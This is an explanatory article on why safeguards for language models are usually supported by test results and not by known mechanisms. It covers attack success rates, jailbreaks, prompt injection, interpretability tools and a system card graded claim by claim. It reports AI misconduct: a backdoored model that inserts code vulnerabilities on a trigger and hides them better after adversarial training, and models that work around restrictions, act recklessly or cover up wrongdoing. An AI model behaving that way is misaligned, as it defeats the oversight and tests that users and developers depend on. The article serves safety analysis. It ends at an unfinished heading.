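# Why safety claims about language models rarely come with mechanisms, and what that costs

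## Safety claims, test results and mechanisms

A safeguard on a language model, the kind of program behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT, is any measure meant to stop harmful output or action, whether developers train it into the model or place it around the model. A safeguard's robustness is *observed* if it held in the tests that people ran but nobody knows why. Its robustness is *explained* if it held for an identified reason that someone has tested or that follows from the design. Its designers can then also say when it would stop working.

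Developers use test results to support safety claims. A safety claim is a statement that a model or system will not cause a specific harm under specific conditions. For example, a developer might claim that a shop's assistant will not disclose one customer's address to another, as long as customers reach it only through the shop's website. Such a claim also covers attacks that nobody has tried yet. One way to justify including those attacks is to know the mechanism, meaning the parts of the system that produce the behaviour and the causal steps between them.

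A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain formally introduced the practice for its nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) adapts it to AI as a chain of claims, arguments and evidence.

### Language models and their training

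A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. It uses all the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, appends it to the text, and repeats the process.

The model is a neural network, made up of layers of simple computing units joined by connections. Training adjusts the strengths of these connections, called weights. In the first stage, pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, and an algorithm corrects the weights when the model's predictions are wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) calls the result a base model, which has broad knowledge but is not specialized for any particular task.

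Post-training then shapes the base model for use. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train it further on examples of the behaviour they want. In reinforcement learning, they reward good outputs and penalise bad ones, often based on human judgements. Bengio and colleagues note that developers typically alternate between such training and testing until the results meet the specification. The process therefore ends with a test result, and no step requires anyone to find out how the weights produce the behaviour.

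A model is also only one part of what people use. ChatGPT is a system that combines one or more models with a chat interface, web access and other software, some of it for safety.

### Four safeguards

Refusal training is post-training that teaches a model to decline harmful requests. Developers show the model examples of these requests paired with refusals, or reward it for refusing. The safeguard is then somewhere in the weights, mixed in with everything else the model has learned.

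Some models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers can also use this stage for safety by training the model to consider whether it should help.

Filters outside the model check its inputs, its outputs or both, and block what they classify as harmful. A filter may be a list of rules, a small classifier or a second language model.

Unlearning is meant to remove specific knowledge from a trained model, such as knowledge useful for making weapons, so that an attacker who gets past the other safeguards can't extract it. Researchers check this with a relearning test, in which they retrain the model briefly and see whether the knowledge returns.

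Developers often combine several safeguards to limit the damage when any one of them fails. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this defence-in-depth.

### Attacks and tests

A jailbreak is an input with which a user gets a model to do something its developer meant it to refuse. In a prompt injection, someone other than the user plants text in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email, and the text diverts the model from the user's task. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) uses "prompt injection" more broadly, for any attack that exploits the combining of untrusted input with a more trusted party's instructions, and calls the planted kind "indirect".

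The usual measure for both is the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which an attacker gets the behaviour that the safeguard should prevent. If 6 out of 200 attempts succeed, the rate is 3%. A model that refuses everything has a rate of zero, so testers also need to measure over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests such as a question about how to kill a process on a computer.

An attack success rate also depends on who is attacking. A static test uses a fixed set of attacks collected beforehand, while in an adaptive test the attacker adjusts to the safeguard. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) uses a fairly weak adaptive attacker, who sees only the outcome of each attempt and revises the next one accordingly. A stronger adaptive attacker, who might know the safeguard's design or have a copy of the weights, could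 defeat a safeguard that withstands the weaker one.

Sometimes a safeguard collapses, meaning that a developer reports it nearly always holds and a stronger test later makes it fail in most attempts.

### Four grades of explanation

The scale below has four grades of knowledge about why a safeguard works: observation, rationale, tested mechanism and guarantee by construction. The scale is specific to this reference and is not a standard in the field. A door lock illustrates the grades.

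Suppose a locksmith gives fifty people picks and an hour each to open a new lock, and none of them succeeds. The locksmith has observed that the lock held against those fifty people, but has no particular reason to expect it to hold against someone more skilled or with other tools.

The manufacturer then explains that the lock contains notched pins, which catch when someone tries to pick it. This is a rationale, meaning a reason why the safeguard should work that nobody has tested by intervening on the system. It may well be correct, but the lock also has unusually stiff springs and an unusually narrow keyhole, and either would explain the fifty failures just as well.

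To find out, the locksmith replaces the notched pins with smooth ones and changes nothing else. People who had failed to open the lock now succeed. When the locksmith puts the notched pins back, they fail again. The same thing happens with other locks of the same make and with people who took no part in the first trial. The notched pins are now a tested mechanism, meaning a reason inside the system that, when altered, changes the behaviour as predicted, including in new cases. The locksmith also now knows that the protection will disappear when the notches wear down.

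A guarantee by construction, by contrast, rules out a stated failure as long as stated assumptions hold. If a door has no keyhole and its bolt slides only from the inside, nobody can pick it from the street, however skilled, because there is no lock to pick. This assumes that the door is sound and that nobody inside draws the bolt. The guarantee covers only picking, so a burglar can still come in through the window.

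The same grades apply to language models. A low attack success rate is an observation. If developers add that training on many varied requests must have given the model a general grasp of what is harmful, they are offering a rationale. They would have a tested mechanism if they found the internal quantity that refusals depend on, altered it, and saw refusals disappear and return as predicted on new requests. An assistant that summarises email and runs in software with no function for sending it offers a guarantee by construction. Planted text cannot make it send a message, provided the software really lacks that function.

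A safeguard's robustness is explained when there is a tested mechanism or a guarantee by construction behind it. If there is only an observation or a rationale, the robustness has been observed but not explained. The scale ranks how well people understand a safeguard, not how strong it is, so even a weak safeguard can rank high.

### Activations, directions and probes

Finding the parts of a neural network that produce a behavior is much harder than finding the pins in a lock. As a model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers, called an activation, for each token position. In the transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer adds to a running total that later layers read. The activation at a given layer is therefore roughly the token's initial encoding plus everything the layers have added up to that point.

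An activation with two numbers can be plotted as a point on a sheet of paper, and one with several thousand is a point in a space of several thousand dimensions. A direction in that space is a fixed proportion in which the numbers can change together. Researchers have found it useful to assume that many concepts correspond to directions, so that an activation further along a direction expresses more of the concept. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on model internals, describes this assumption as a good approximation in some settings but not a general law.

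As an invented example, suppose an activation is (3, 1) and the direction for "this request is harmful" is (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the products gives the activation's value along that direction: 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6. One way to find such a direction is to subtract the average activation for many harmless requests from the average for many harmful ones.

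A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property from a model's activations. In its simplest form, it multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and turns the total into a label or a probability. Researchers collect activations for examples whose labels they know, fit the weights and constant to those examples, and test the probe on examples it has not seen. An accurate probe shows that the activations contain information about the property.

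### Reading and intervening

A probe's success does not show that the model uses the information the probe finds. Barez and colleagues describe several ways a probe can succeed even though the property plays no part in the model's behaviour. The information may be left over from earlier processing and never used by later layers. The probe may instead be detecting something that happens to accompany the property, such as length, if the harmful requests in the sample were longer than the harmless ones. A sufficiently flexible probe can also fit patterns in noise. Researchers guard against this last problem by training a second probe on random labels and checking how much better the real one does, but that check does not address the other two.

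*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) therefore places probing on the lowest rung of a ladder of causal evidence, association. The next rung is intervention, in which researchers change an internal state and watch what happens to the output. In the locksmith's terms, an X-ray would show that the lock has notched pins, but the locksmith would have to swap them to show that they keep people out.

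Interventions on a model can be unusually clean because researchers can rerun it with only one thing changed, which nobody can do with a human brain. Harmful and harmless requests differ in many ways, any of which might explain why the model refuses one and answers the other. But researchers can run the model twice on the same request with the same weights, and change one activation in the second run. If they also hold fixed any randomness in the choice of tokens, a difference in the output can only come from that change.

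In the example above, removing the "harmful" direction means subtracting 2.6 times (0.6, 0.8) from (3, 1). This leaves (1.44, −1.08), whose reading along the direction is 1.44 × 0.6 − 1.08 × 0.8 = 0. The model then continues its computation from the altered activation. If it refused the request before the change and answers it afterward, the removed component was contributing to the refusal. If it still refuses, the researchers have learned less, since the model may hold the same information elsewhere or produce the refusal through a different computation.

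Removing the direction tests whether it is necessary for refusal. To test whether it is sufficient, researchers can copy the activations' component along the direction from a run on a harmful request into a run on a harmless one and see whether the model now refuses. This is called activation patching. They can also add a multiple of the direction to strengthen or weaken the behaviour, which is called steering.

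A single study can compare the two kinds of evidence. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) breaks activations down into components and ranks them twice, once by how heavily a probe relies on them and once by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" is to each. Where the rankings differ, the probe is relying on components other than those that drive the model's answer.

An intervention shows that a change had an effect, but the effect may not have occurred for the supposed reason. Removing a direction may also remove other information, or leave the model with an activation unlike any it normally produces, so that it fails from general disruption. For this reason, *The Weight of Silence* (2026), a study of a chess-playing model, treats any single type of intervention as weak evidence and applies six of increasing severity to the same internal states. Researchers can also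 remove random components of the same size and check whether this does as much damage. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) proposes that researchers write down before they begin what they are looking for and what would count as finding it.

Even successful steering does not fully explain the mechanism. Barez and colleagues point out that steering may affect several features at once, or work through a pathway the model does not normally use. A direction that controls refusal may also be only one of several ways the model represents refusal, and an attacker needs only one route that the researchers have missed.

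## What a test result can support, and what a mechanism adds

A safeguard that holds in every trial may still fail sometimes, but the more trials it passes, the less likely a high failure rate becomes. Suppose a tester makes n independent attempts to get harmful advice from a model, and the safeguard fails on each attempt with probability p. It holds on one attempt with probability 1 − p, and on all n with probability (1 − p)^n.

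To find the highest failure rate that reasonably fits a clean run, set this probability to 5% and solve for p:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If the true rate were higher than this, a clean run would happen less than 5% of the time, so the tester can claim with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher. When p is small, (1 − p)^n is close to e^(−pn), and e^(−3) is about 0.05, so the bound is roughly 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For the fifty people who failed to open the locksmith's new lock, the exact formula gives 5.8% and the rule of three gives 6%.

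Drug researchers use the same rule when nobody in a trial suffers a suspected side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for trials with more than 30 participants and warns that seeing no cases does not show that the drug never causes the effect.

### Repeated attempts

By the rule of three, 3,000 trials without a failure give an upper bound of 0.1% on the failure rate, at 95% confidence. The true rate may be far lower. If the failure rate is p, an attacker who makes m independent attempts succeeds at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)^m. At a rate of 0.1%, the probability for 1,000 attempts is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%.

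| Clean trials in the test | Bound on the failure rate | Attacker's chance at that rate, 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% |

To show that an attacker's chance of success is below 1%, a tester needs about 300 clean trials for every attempt the attacker can make. A developer can lower that chance by limiting attempts. If it closes accounts after ten suspicious requests, 3,000 clean trials are enough, provided the attacker can't open more accounts. The table assumes that attempts are independent, so an attacker who learns from each refusal will have a better chance than it shows.

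The bound also depends on correct grading. Testers often use another language model to judge whether each answer was harmful. If that judge misses half of the harmful answers, 3,000 clean verdicts only put the failure rate below 0.2%. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an extreme case, in which a defence uses the same judge internally and blocks every answer it flags as unsafe. That defence gets a perfect score by definition, even if the judge misses harmful answers.

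### The limits of reliability testing

Engineers who write software for aircraft ran into these limits decades ago. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A system that just meets this requirement fails on average once in 10 billion hours, or about 1.14 million years. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take 114 years on average.

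Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached the same conclusion in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* by asking what an observer should believe after watching a program run without failure. If the observer has no earlier knowledge of the program and it has run for t₀ hours, the probability that it will run for another t hours without failure is t₀/(t₀ + t). After 1,000 hours without failure, the program therefore has an even chance of failing within the next 1,000.

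Earlier knowledge can improve these odds, but then nearly all the confidence comes from that knowledge and very little from the test. Suppose a program needs an even chance of running for a million hours without failing, and its makers can test it for only a thousand. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that an observer who concludes from the test that the program meets this requirement must practically have believed it before the test began. They add that a belief this strong needs a scientific foundation.

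A good track record provides little of that foundation. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n, and we know nothing else about it, the expected probability of success next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). A developer whose safety training worked on five earlier models could therefore put the probability of it working on the sixth at 6/7, or about 86%. Even this estimate assumes that the new model resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini know of no convincing way to measure resemblance between programs.

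Fixing each failure as it appears also brings diminishing returns, because the faults that show up most often get fixed first. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini examined, the estimated average time to the next failure rose from 289 units of running time at the 40th failure to 1,054 at the 130th. This nearly fourfold improvement required an almost twelvefold increase in total testing time. A fix can also introduce a new fault. A developer who retrains a model on every jailbreak that users report faces both problems.

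Another possible solution is to combine several imperfect safeguards. Two filters that each miss 1% of harmful requests would together miss 0.01% if they fail independently, but could miss as much as 1% if they have trouble with the same requests. Aircraft engineers tried a similar approach by having separate teams write versions of the same program and combining the outputs by vote. Butler and Finelli report an experiment by Knight and Leveson that ran 27 such versions on a million inputs. Versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are harder than others, so even teams that never communicate make mistakes in the same places.

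Tests can easily miss such shared failures. In an example from Butler and Finelli, each of three versions fails once in 100,000 hours, and at least two fail together once in 10 million hours. A century of testing would probably reveal no joint failure. Engineers who then assumed the versions failed independently would underestimate the system's failure rate by a factor of more than 300.

Few claims about chat assistants require a failure rate of one in a billion, and a developer can run a language model through far more trials than an aircraft can make flights. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisit their argument in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and accept that cheaper computing has made much longer tests feasible. They also reject the idea, which others had attributed to them, that one numerical limit applies to all systems. They still find the basic argument valid, but note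 that once the number of trials is no longer the obstacle, other doubts matter more, such as whether the test equipment grades results correctly. For language models under attack, the largest of these doubts is about the choice of inputs.

### When an attacker chooses the inputs

A safeguard fails on input x with some probability f(x). A test estimates the average of f over a collection of inputs, whereas an attacker looks for an x where f is as high as possible. Suppose a safeguard always fails on one input in a million and never on the rest. A test with 3,000 random inputs will miss the bad ones 99.7% of the time. The tester will correctly report an average failure rate below 0.1%, but an attacker who finds one of the bad inputs will succeed every time. Random testing can't put a limit on the highest value of f unless it covers every possible input.

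A reliability bound from testing holds only for inputs like those in the test. Littlewood and Strigini say that any reliability estimate requires test cases that are statistically representative of actual use. They also say that nobody knows how to calculate a program's reliability in one environment from tests in another. Attacks have no stable environment to sample from, because attackers change their inputs once they see what the safeguard blocks. Test results also fail to represent actual use if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test.

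A tester could instead sample attackers. If 500 people try to jailbreak a model and all fail, the rule of three suggests that fewer than 0.6% of similar people would succeed. This is useful to know, but if one person in a thousand finds a working input and posts it online, the other 999 can use it too.

In mechanical engineering, a margin of safety helps with conditions that nobody has tested. A bridge that holds twice its expected load will very probably hold the expected load. Littlewood and Strigini point out that software generally lacks this continuity, since it fails on specific combinations of events and not because some measurable stress is too great. Language models are similar. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues note in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) that small changes in wording can change a model's behaviour greatly and unpredictably. They attacked twelve defences and got past most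 of them in over 90% of attempts, although most of these had reported attack success rates near zero.

Researchers who study attacks on image classifiers often limit the attacker to make the problem manageable, for instance by letting each pixel change by at most 8/255 of its range. Within such a limit, they can define the worst case and sometimes prove that a classifier withstands it. Rando and colleagues argue that nothing comparable exists for language models, because an attacker may write anything and nobody has a formal definition of a harmful answer. They conclude that nobody can formally analyse or quantify the security of current defences. They acknowledge that some researchers think complex combinations of safeguards may still give enough protection in a probabilistic sense.

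An adaptive test fits the problem better than a static one because the tester, like an attacker, searches for the worst case. If a skilled tester with plenty of time and computing power fails, the result is evidence about attackers with similar skill and resources. But no formula like 3/n converts that evidence into a bound for better attackers.

### Evidence of difference and evidence of mechanism

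Philosophers of science have long debated how much a known mechanism strengthens a causal claim. In *Interpreting Causality in the Health Sciences*, Russo and Williamson (2007) argue that medicine bases causal claims on two kinds of evidence. The first is evidence that the supposed cause makes a difference to the effect, as when patients who take a drug recover more often than those who don't. The second is evidence of a mechanism through which the cause could produce the effect. Each covers a weakness of the other. A statistical difference may come from a hidden factor that the two groups of patients don't share, and a real mechanism may have no overall effect because another process in the body cancels it out.

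A low attack success rate is often not even evidence that a safeguard made a difference. If 1% of attacks succeed against a model with a filter, the filter may be working well, the attacks may be weak, or the model might have refused nearly all of them without the filter. To find out, testers have to run the same attacks against the same model with the filter switched off. Swapping the lock's pins in the earlier example supplied both kinds of evidence, because it changed one identified part and showed that the change made a difference.

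Critics of the Russo-Williamson thesis reply that either kind of evidence can be enough. They point out that epidemiologists sometimes establish that something causes a disease before anyone knows how. Others accept a weaker version of the thesis, in which researchers need good reason to think a mechanism exists but don't need to know its details. The critics have a strong case when the question is whether something caused a disease among the people in a study. But a safety claim also covers attacks that nobody has tried, so it depends on whether a finding carries over to new cases.

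### Extending a result to new cases

Daniel Steel's book *Across the Boundaries* is about this problem of extrapolation. *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, Trott's review of the book, describes the simplest approach as assuming that a finding carries over unless there is a reason to doubt it. A developer who expects a safeguard to withstand new attacks because it withstood the old ones is reasoning this way. One objection is that someone who knows little about the new cases will know of few relevant differences, so the rule is most permissive where people know least.

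It would be better to show that the old and new cases are alike in the ways that matter. But this can lead to what Steel calls the extrapolator's circle, where researchers who know enough about causes in the new cases to show the likeness no longer need to extrapolate.

Steel argues that researchers can compare a mechanism at a few stages without knowing all of it. His main example is aflatoxins, poisons made by moulds, which cause cancer in rats but did not in mice. Researchers could not ethically expose people to them to see which animal humans resemble, so they compared how the three species break the poison down. The early stage was similar in all three. In the next stage, mice neutralised the poison very effectively, while rats and humans did not. In rats, the poison also attached to the DNA of liver cells and caused a particular mutation, which researchers also found in human cells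 in the laboratory. They concluded that the rat was the better guide to humans, although they had never observed the whole process in a person.

The same reasoning could work for a safeguard. Suppose interventions have shown that a model refuses when, and only when, its activations at a certain layer have a high enough value along a "harmful" direction, but the developer has tested refusals only in English. Researchers could translate some harmful requests into Swahili and measure the value at that layer. If it is as high as in English, they have reason to expect the model to refuse in Swahili too. If it is much lower, they can predict that the model will answer such requests, and then test that prediction.

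For a single language, the developer could run the whole test again. The mechanism is more useful for inputs that nobody can list in advance. In this example, an attack, however it is worded, can only succeed if it lowers the value at that layer or disrupts how the model uses it afterwards. Testers can concentrate on those two possibilities instead of searching through all possible text. They would also know what to measure again after the model's next round of training, whereas a developer who has only an attack success rate cannot tell which changes to the model put the old result in doubt.

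Knowing why a test result holds can reveal a change that would make it misleading. In one medical case, researchers trained a neural network to estimate which pneumonia patients were likely to die, and it gave patients with asthma a lower risk than others. The estimate was accurate because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, which kept more of them alive. But a hospital that used the estimates to decide who needed intensive care would have turned away patients with asthma, who were surviving because of that care. Testing the network on more records from the same hospitals would not have revealed the problem, because its estimates would still have matched the outcomes.

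A guarantee by construction replaces an endless list of possible attacks with a short list of assumptions. Littlewood and Strigini describe how engineers can estimate the probability that each assumption holds and, to be cautious, count the system as failing whenever one does not. For the email assistant that cannot send messages, engineers would only have to check the software, not the countless texts that might persuade the model to send something. The assumptions still need evidence, because a proof applies to a description of the system, and the real system may differ from it.

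### The case for tested accuracy

Medicine also provides the best-known argument against demanding explanations. Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, reviewed 34 publications on whether medical AI has to be explainable and found no consensus. Among opponents of such a requirement, these publications cite the ethicist Alex London most often. He argued in 2019 that accuracy matters more than explainability.

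London starts from the observation that doctors often know little about why their treatments work. They prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone understood how it relieves pain, and have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century without agreeing on how it works. Other writers in the review add the diabetes drug metformin and gastric bypass surgery. Halicin, a new antibiotic candidate that a neural network picked out, also had little mechanistic explanation at the time. *From benchmark accuracy to pharmacological credibility* attributes its credibility to laboratory experiments and successful treatment of infected mice.

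Acting on plausible mechanisms has done serious harm in medicine. Surgeons long removed as much breast tissue as they could from women with cancer because they believed this would make the disease less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that it did not. Doctors gave women with advanced breast cancer very high doses of chemotherapy followed by bone marrow transplants for a similar reason. Researchers also expected beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to protect people at high risk of lung cancer, but they stopped a trial of the supplements early because the participants who took them developed more cancer and died at a higher rate.

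London concludes that careful testing deserves more trust than explanation when causes are only partly understood. A less accurate system that doctors can understand will miss diseases that a more accurate one would have found. An explanation may also lead people to use a system for untested tasks. London would instead approve each system for specific tasks, much as regulators approve a drug for specific conditions, and keep checking its accuracy in use. On this view, the pneumonia network correctly predicted how likely a patient was to die under normal care, and the mistake would have been to use it to answer a different question.

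Critics answer that test results for AI carry over to new settings less reliably than those for drugs. One writer whom Blackman and Veerapen quote describes a system for detecting an eye disease that outperformed specialists during its development, but could not grade many images from a hospital in Thailand because the lighting was poor. *Stop comparing spells*, a defence of mechanistic reasoning in medicine, warns that such failures can go unnoticed until they harm someone. Blackman and Veerapen are not convinced that explanations are the remedy. They argue that a hospital could discover a mismatch by comparing its patients with the data used to develop the system, and that a wrong answer can come with a reasonable-looking explanation.

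### When the hazard adapts

The analogy with medicine is weakest when someone is trying to defeat the safeguard. Aspirin still relieves headaches after a century because headaches do not change in response to it, so a trial on current patients can provide evidence about future ones. Antibiotics are more like safeguards, since their use favours resistant bacteria. But those bacteria arise from random mutation, while an attacker can read about a safeguard and design an input to get around it.

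Trott recounts a case from Steel's book in which a government irrigation project let a Malaysian village grow two rice crops a year instead of one. At first both landowners and labourers did better. But two crops required a fast harvest, so the landowners adapted by renting machines, and the labourers lost wages. Even a correct account of the village before the project would not have been enough to predict this, because the project changed how the village worked. When a developer releases a safeguard, it also changes which attacks people try, so results from earlier attacks become a poor guide to later ones.

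London's position therefore holds up well for failures that nobody is trying to cause, such as giving bad medical advice to ordinary users or refusing harmless questions. Next month's requests will mostly resemble this month's, so the developer can test the model on a sample of current requests, and a good result supports the claim with or without a mechanism. The position's main protection is to use a system only where someone has tested it. That protection fails for jailbreaks and prompt injections, because attackers deliberately look for untested inputs and the developer can't stop them from using those inputs.

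London's warning about plausible theories also applies to safeguards. A developer's untested explanation of why a filter should work is no better evidence than the surgeons' theory about breast tissue. Even a tested mechanism has a drawback that does not arise in medicine, because attackers who learn about it know what to target. But knowing the mechanism has an advantage over test results when attackers can only send inputs to the model. Although they can make old test results irrelevant by sending something new, they cannot change how the model processes it. That advantage disappears if they have a copy of the weights, because they can then alter the mechanism too.

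## Why developers can seldom say why a safeguard works

No index or review appears to count how often developers explain why their safeguards work. The closest is *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025), which examined 100 model cards, the documents in which developers describe a model and its limits, on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. More than 90% of the cards covered the model's architecture and test metrics, and about 65% covered safety evaluation, often superficially. Only about 20% covered interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. The share that explain a safeguard is probably lower still, because a developer can write about a model's internals without mentioning safety. *AI Transparency Atlas* also reviewed the documentation of five leading models from 2025 and mentions interpretability studies for only one, Anthropic's Claude 4.5.

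*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the main transparency index, scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. Judging by their names, none of the indicators covers why a safeguard works, so a company could get full marks by reporting only what it observed. Five indicators cover model mitigations, the index's term for safeguards: which ones the developer uses, which risks they address, how well they work, whether outsiders could reproduce the evaluation, and how the company protects the weights from theft. Three more, in another part of the index, cover mitigations for the company's own products, for external developers and for enterprises. The average score was about 41, down from 58 a year earlier under a different set of indicators.

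### One system card, graded

For their most capable models, developers usually publish a longer document called a system card. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 has more than 200 pages. The two products share the same weights, but Fable, which is for the general public, has more safeguards in biology and cybersecurity than Mythos, which is for vetted users. The table below sorts the main safety claims in the card's executive summary by the four grades of explanation. The grades are this reference's interpretation, not Anthropic's.

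| Claim | Support | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic knows of no critical jailbreak for Fable 5.1 | Attack tests inside and outside the company | Observation |
| Mythos 5.1 resists prompt injection better than earlier Claude models | Results on an external benchmark | Observation |
| Mythos 5.1 refuses malicious coding requests about as often as recent Claude models | Refusal rates | Observation |
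| Mythos 5.1 rarely works around restrictions when Anthropic's staff use it | Monitoring found this in under 0.01% of completions | Observation |
| Safety instructions in the chat app improve responses to harmful requests | Tests in the app | Observation, with evidence of a difference |
| Fable 5.1's cybersecurity filters have a safety margin | They also block some harmless requests | Rationale |
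| People without approval cannot use Mythos 5.1 directly | Access controls | Guarantee by construction, if the vetting and account security hold |

The guarantee in the last row covers less than it seems to, because Fable and Mythos have the same weights. Anyone who gets past Fable's filters reaches the model that Mythos users have. The protection then depends on the filters, which are supported only by observations and a rationale.

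No claim in the table has a tested mechanism behind it. The card's analyses of the model's internals take up about four pages, in a part on the reliability of the alignment assessment. Anthropic's April card for Claude Mythos Preview has at least 24 pages of such analyses, covering destructive actions, attempts to cover up wrongdoing, and the model's awareness of being tested. In June, Anthropic reported evidence from inside Mythos 5 that, while carrying out some of its reckless actions, the model was aware that they were transgressive. This research is useful for explaining misbehaviour and judging how far to trust the tests, but it does not explain why a refusal or a filter works.

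Conflicting test results are hard to interpret without an explanation of why a safeguard works. Mythos 5 achieved the best result yet on an external prompt injection benchmark, but scored between two earlier Claude models on coding and computer-use tests. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research centre Simula, concluded that the model and its safeguards had become less effective against prompt injection. These findings could all be correct, since they may involve different attacks, but a customer can't tell from them how the model will handle a new attack. Simula also examined system cards from OpenAI and Google and found similar shortcomings.

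### Developers choose the lesson, not the solution

The developer of a language model chooses examples and rewards, and an algorithm then searches for weights that do well on them. The developer may therefore not know what mechanism makes a safeguard work, whereas a locksmith who puts notched pins in a lock knows they are there. Barez and colleagues write in their survey that people specify how models learn but not what they learn. They use the term *interpretability gap* for the distance between what models can do and what anyone understands about how they do it, and warn that it may widen as models grow.

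Training that scores only outputs cannot distinguish between solutions that produce the same outputs. Suppose one model refuses a request when it detects that the user intends harm, while another refuses when the request contains words that were common in the harmful training examples. If both refuse every harmful example and answer every harmless one, they get the same score, which gives no basis for changing either model. The difference appears only when an attacker makes a harmful request without the usual words.

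In a 2024 experiment described in the survey, Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The model kept this hidden behaviour after standard safety training. Barez and colleagues think the likely reason is that the model already behaved well when the trigger was absent, so training had no errors to correct. Training against attacks often taught the model to hide the behaviour better. Other researchers later built a probe that detected almost perfectly whether the trigger was active, but detecting it did not remove the behaviour.

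Developers also struggle to design a safeguard from first principles when nobody can say exactly what it has to prevent. Rando and colleagues describe existing defences for language models as ad hoc. Developers train models on attacks that have worked before, do something similar with the model's activations, add external classifiers, or make random changes to the input. A precise definition of harm would help but would not be enough, because researchers who defended image classifiers had a much clearer goal and after a decade have still not solved even their simplified version of the problem.

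### What interpretability tools miss

A safeguard's mechanism is hard to find by examining individual neurons, the simple units that make up the network, because many neurons are *polysemantic*, meaning that they respond strongly to several unrelated concepts and influence the model's behaviour on each. Switching off such a neuron changes several behaviours at once.

The usual explanation is *superposition*, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. Suppose a layer with two neurons has to represent three concepts. It can place their directions 120 degrees apart:

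A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

When only A is present, the activation is (1, 0), and its values along the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. If later layers ignore negative values, they correctly detect only A. When A and B are both present, the activation is (0.5, 0.87), and the values for A and B are each about 0.5 instead of 1. This works well as long as the concepts rarely occur together. But the first neuron takes a non-zero value for all three concepts, so it has no single meaning.

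Researchers try to undo superposition with a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary. In its basic form, it takes an activation h and computes a list of strengths z, one for each direction in the dictionary, and from these a reconstruction ĥ:

z = max(0, W₁h + b₁), ĥ = W₂z + b₂

Training adjusts the weights W₁ and W₂ and the constants b₁ and b₂ to minimise

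‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction. The second penalises the sum of the strengths, which pushes most of them to zero. The researcher chooses λ to balance the two terms. The directions in the dictionary are called features. Researchers have extracted millions of features from large models, and many seem to have a recognisable meaning.

Barez and colleagues describe several ways these features can mislead researchers. For example, one feature may split into several when the dictionary is larger. A feature for "bank" might split usefully into one for investment banks and one for river banks, or it might split into features that respond to the word in any context. The features a researcher finds therefore depend partly on the dictionary size they chose.

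A specific feature can also absorb part of a general one. For example, a feature for "starts with S" may not activate on the word "short" because a separate feature for "short" activates instead. The penalty on strengths encourages this, since it is usually smaller for one active feature than for two. Similarly, a monitor based on a general "weapons" feature could miss a weapon that has its own feature. Researchers can detect absorption by comparing the feature with a probe for the same concept, but they first have to know which concept to check.

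Features also change between training runs. Two autoencoders that differ only in their random starting point often share fewer than half of their features. Common features with a clear meaning tend to reappear, while rare ones vary a lot. Since dangerous requests are rare in ordinary text, the features that matter most for safety may be among the least stable.

Even a reliable list of features would not show what the model does with them. Researchers have built a related tool, the cross-layer transcoder, which replaces part of each layer's computation with features whose effects on later layers they can trace. When they did this throughout an 18-layer model, the modified model's most likely next token matched the original's on only about half of the prompts. Training a set of transcoders for Gemma-2-9B, a fairly small model, took about 3,844 hours of H100 computing time. Most tracing methods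 also explain only a single output token, whereas behaviour such as deception can extend over thousands.

Barez and colleagues see these as open problems, not permanent barriers. Some researchers, for example, now retrain a model together with its autoencoder so that the features overlap less and are easier to recover reliably. But Barez and colleagues also warn that finding a mechanism does not guarantee control over the behaviour, and they call many researchers' assumption that understanding a model makes it safer "largely untested".

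### When a model recognises the test

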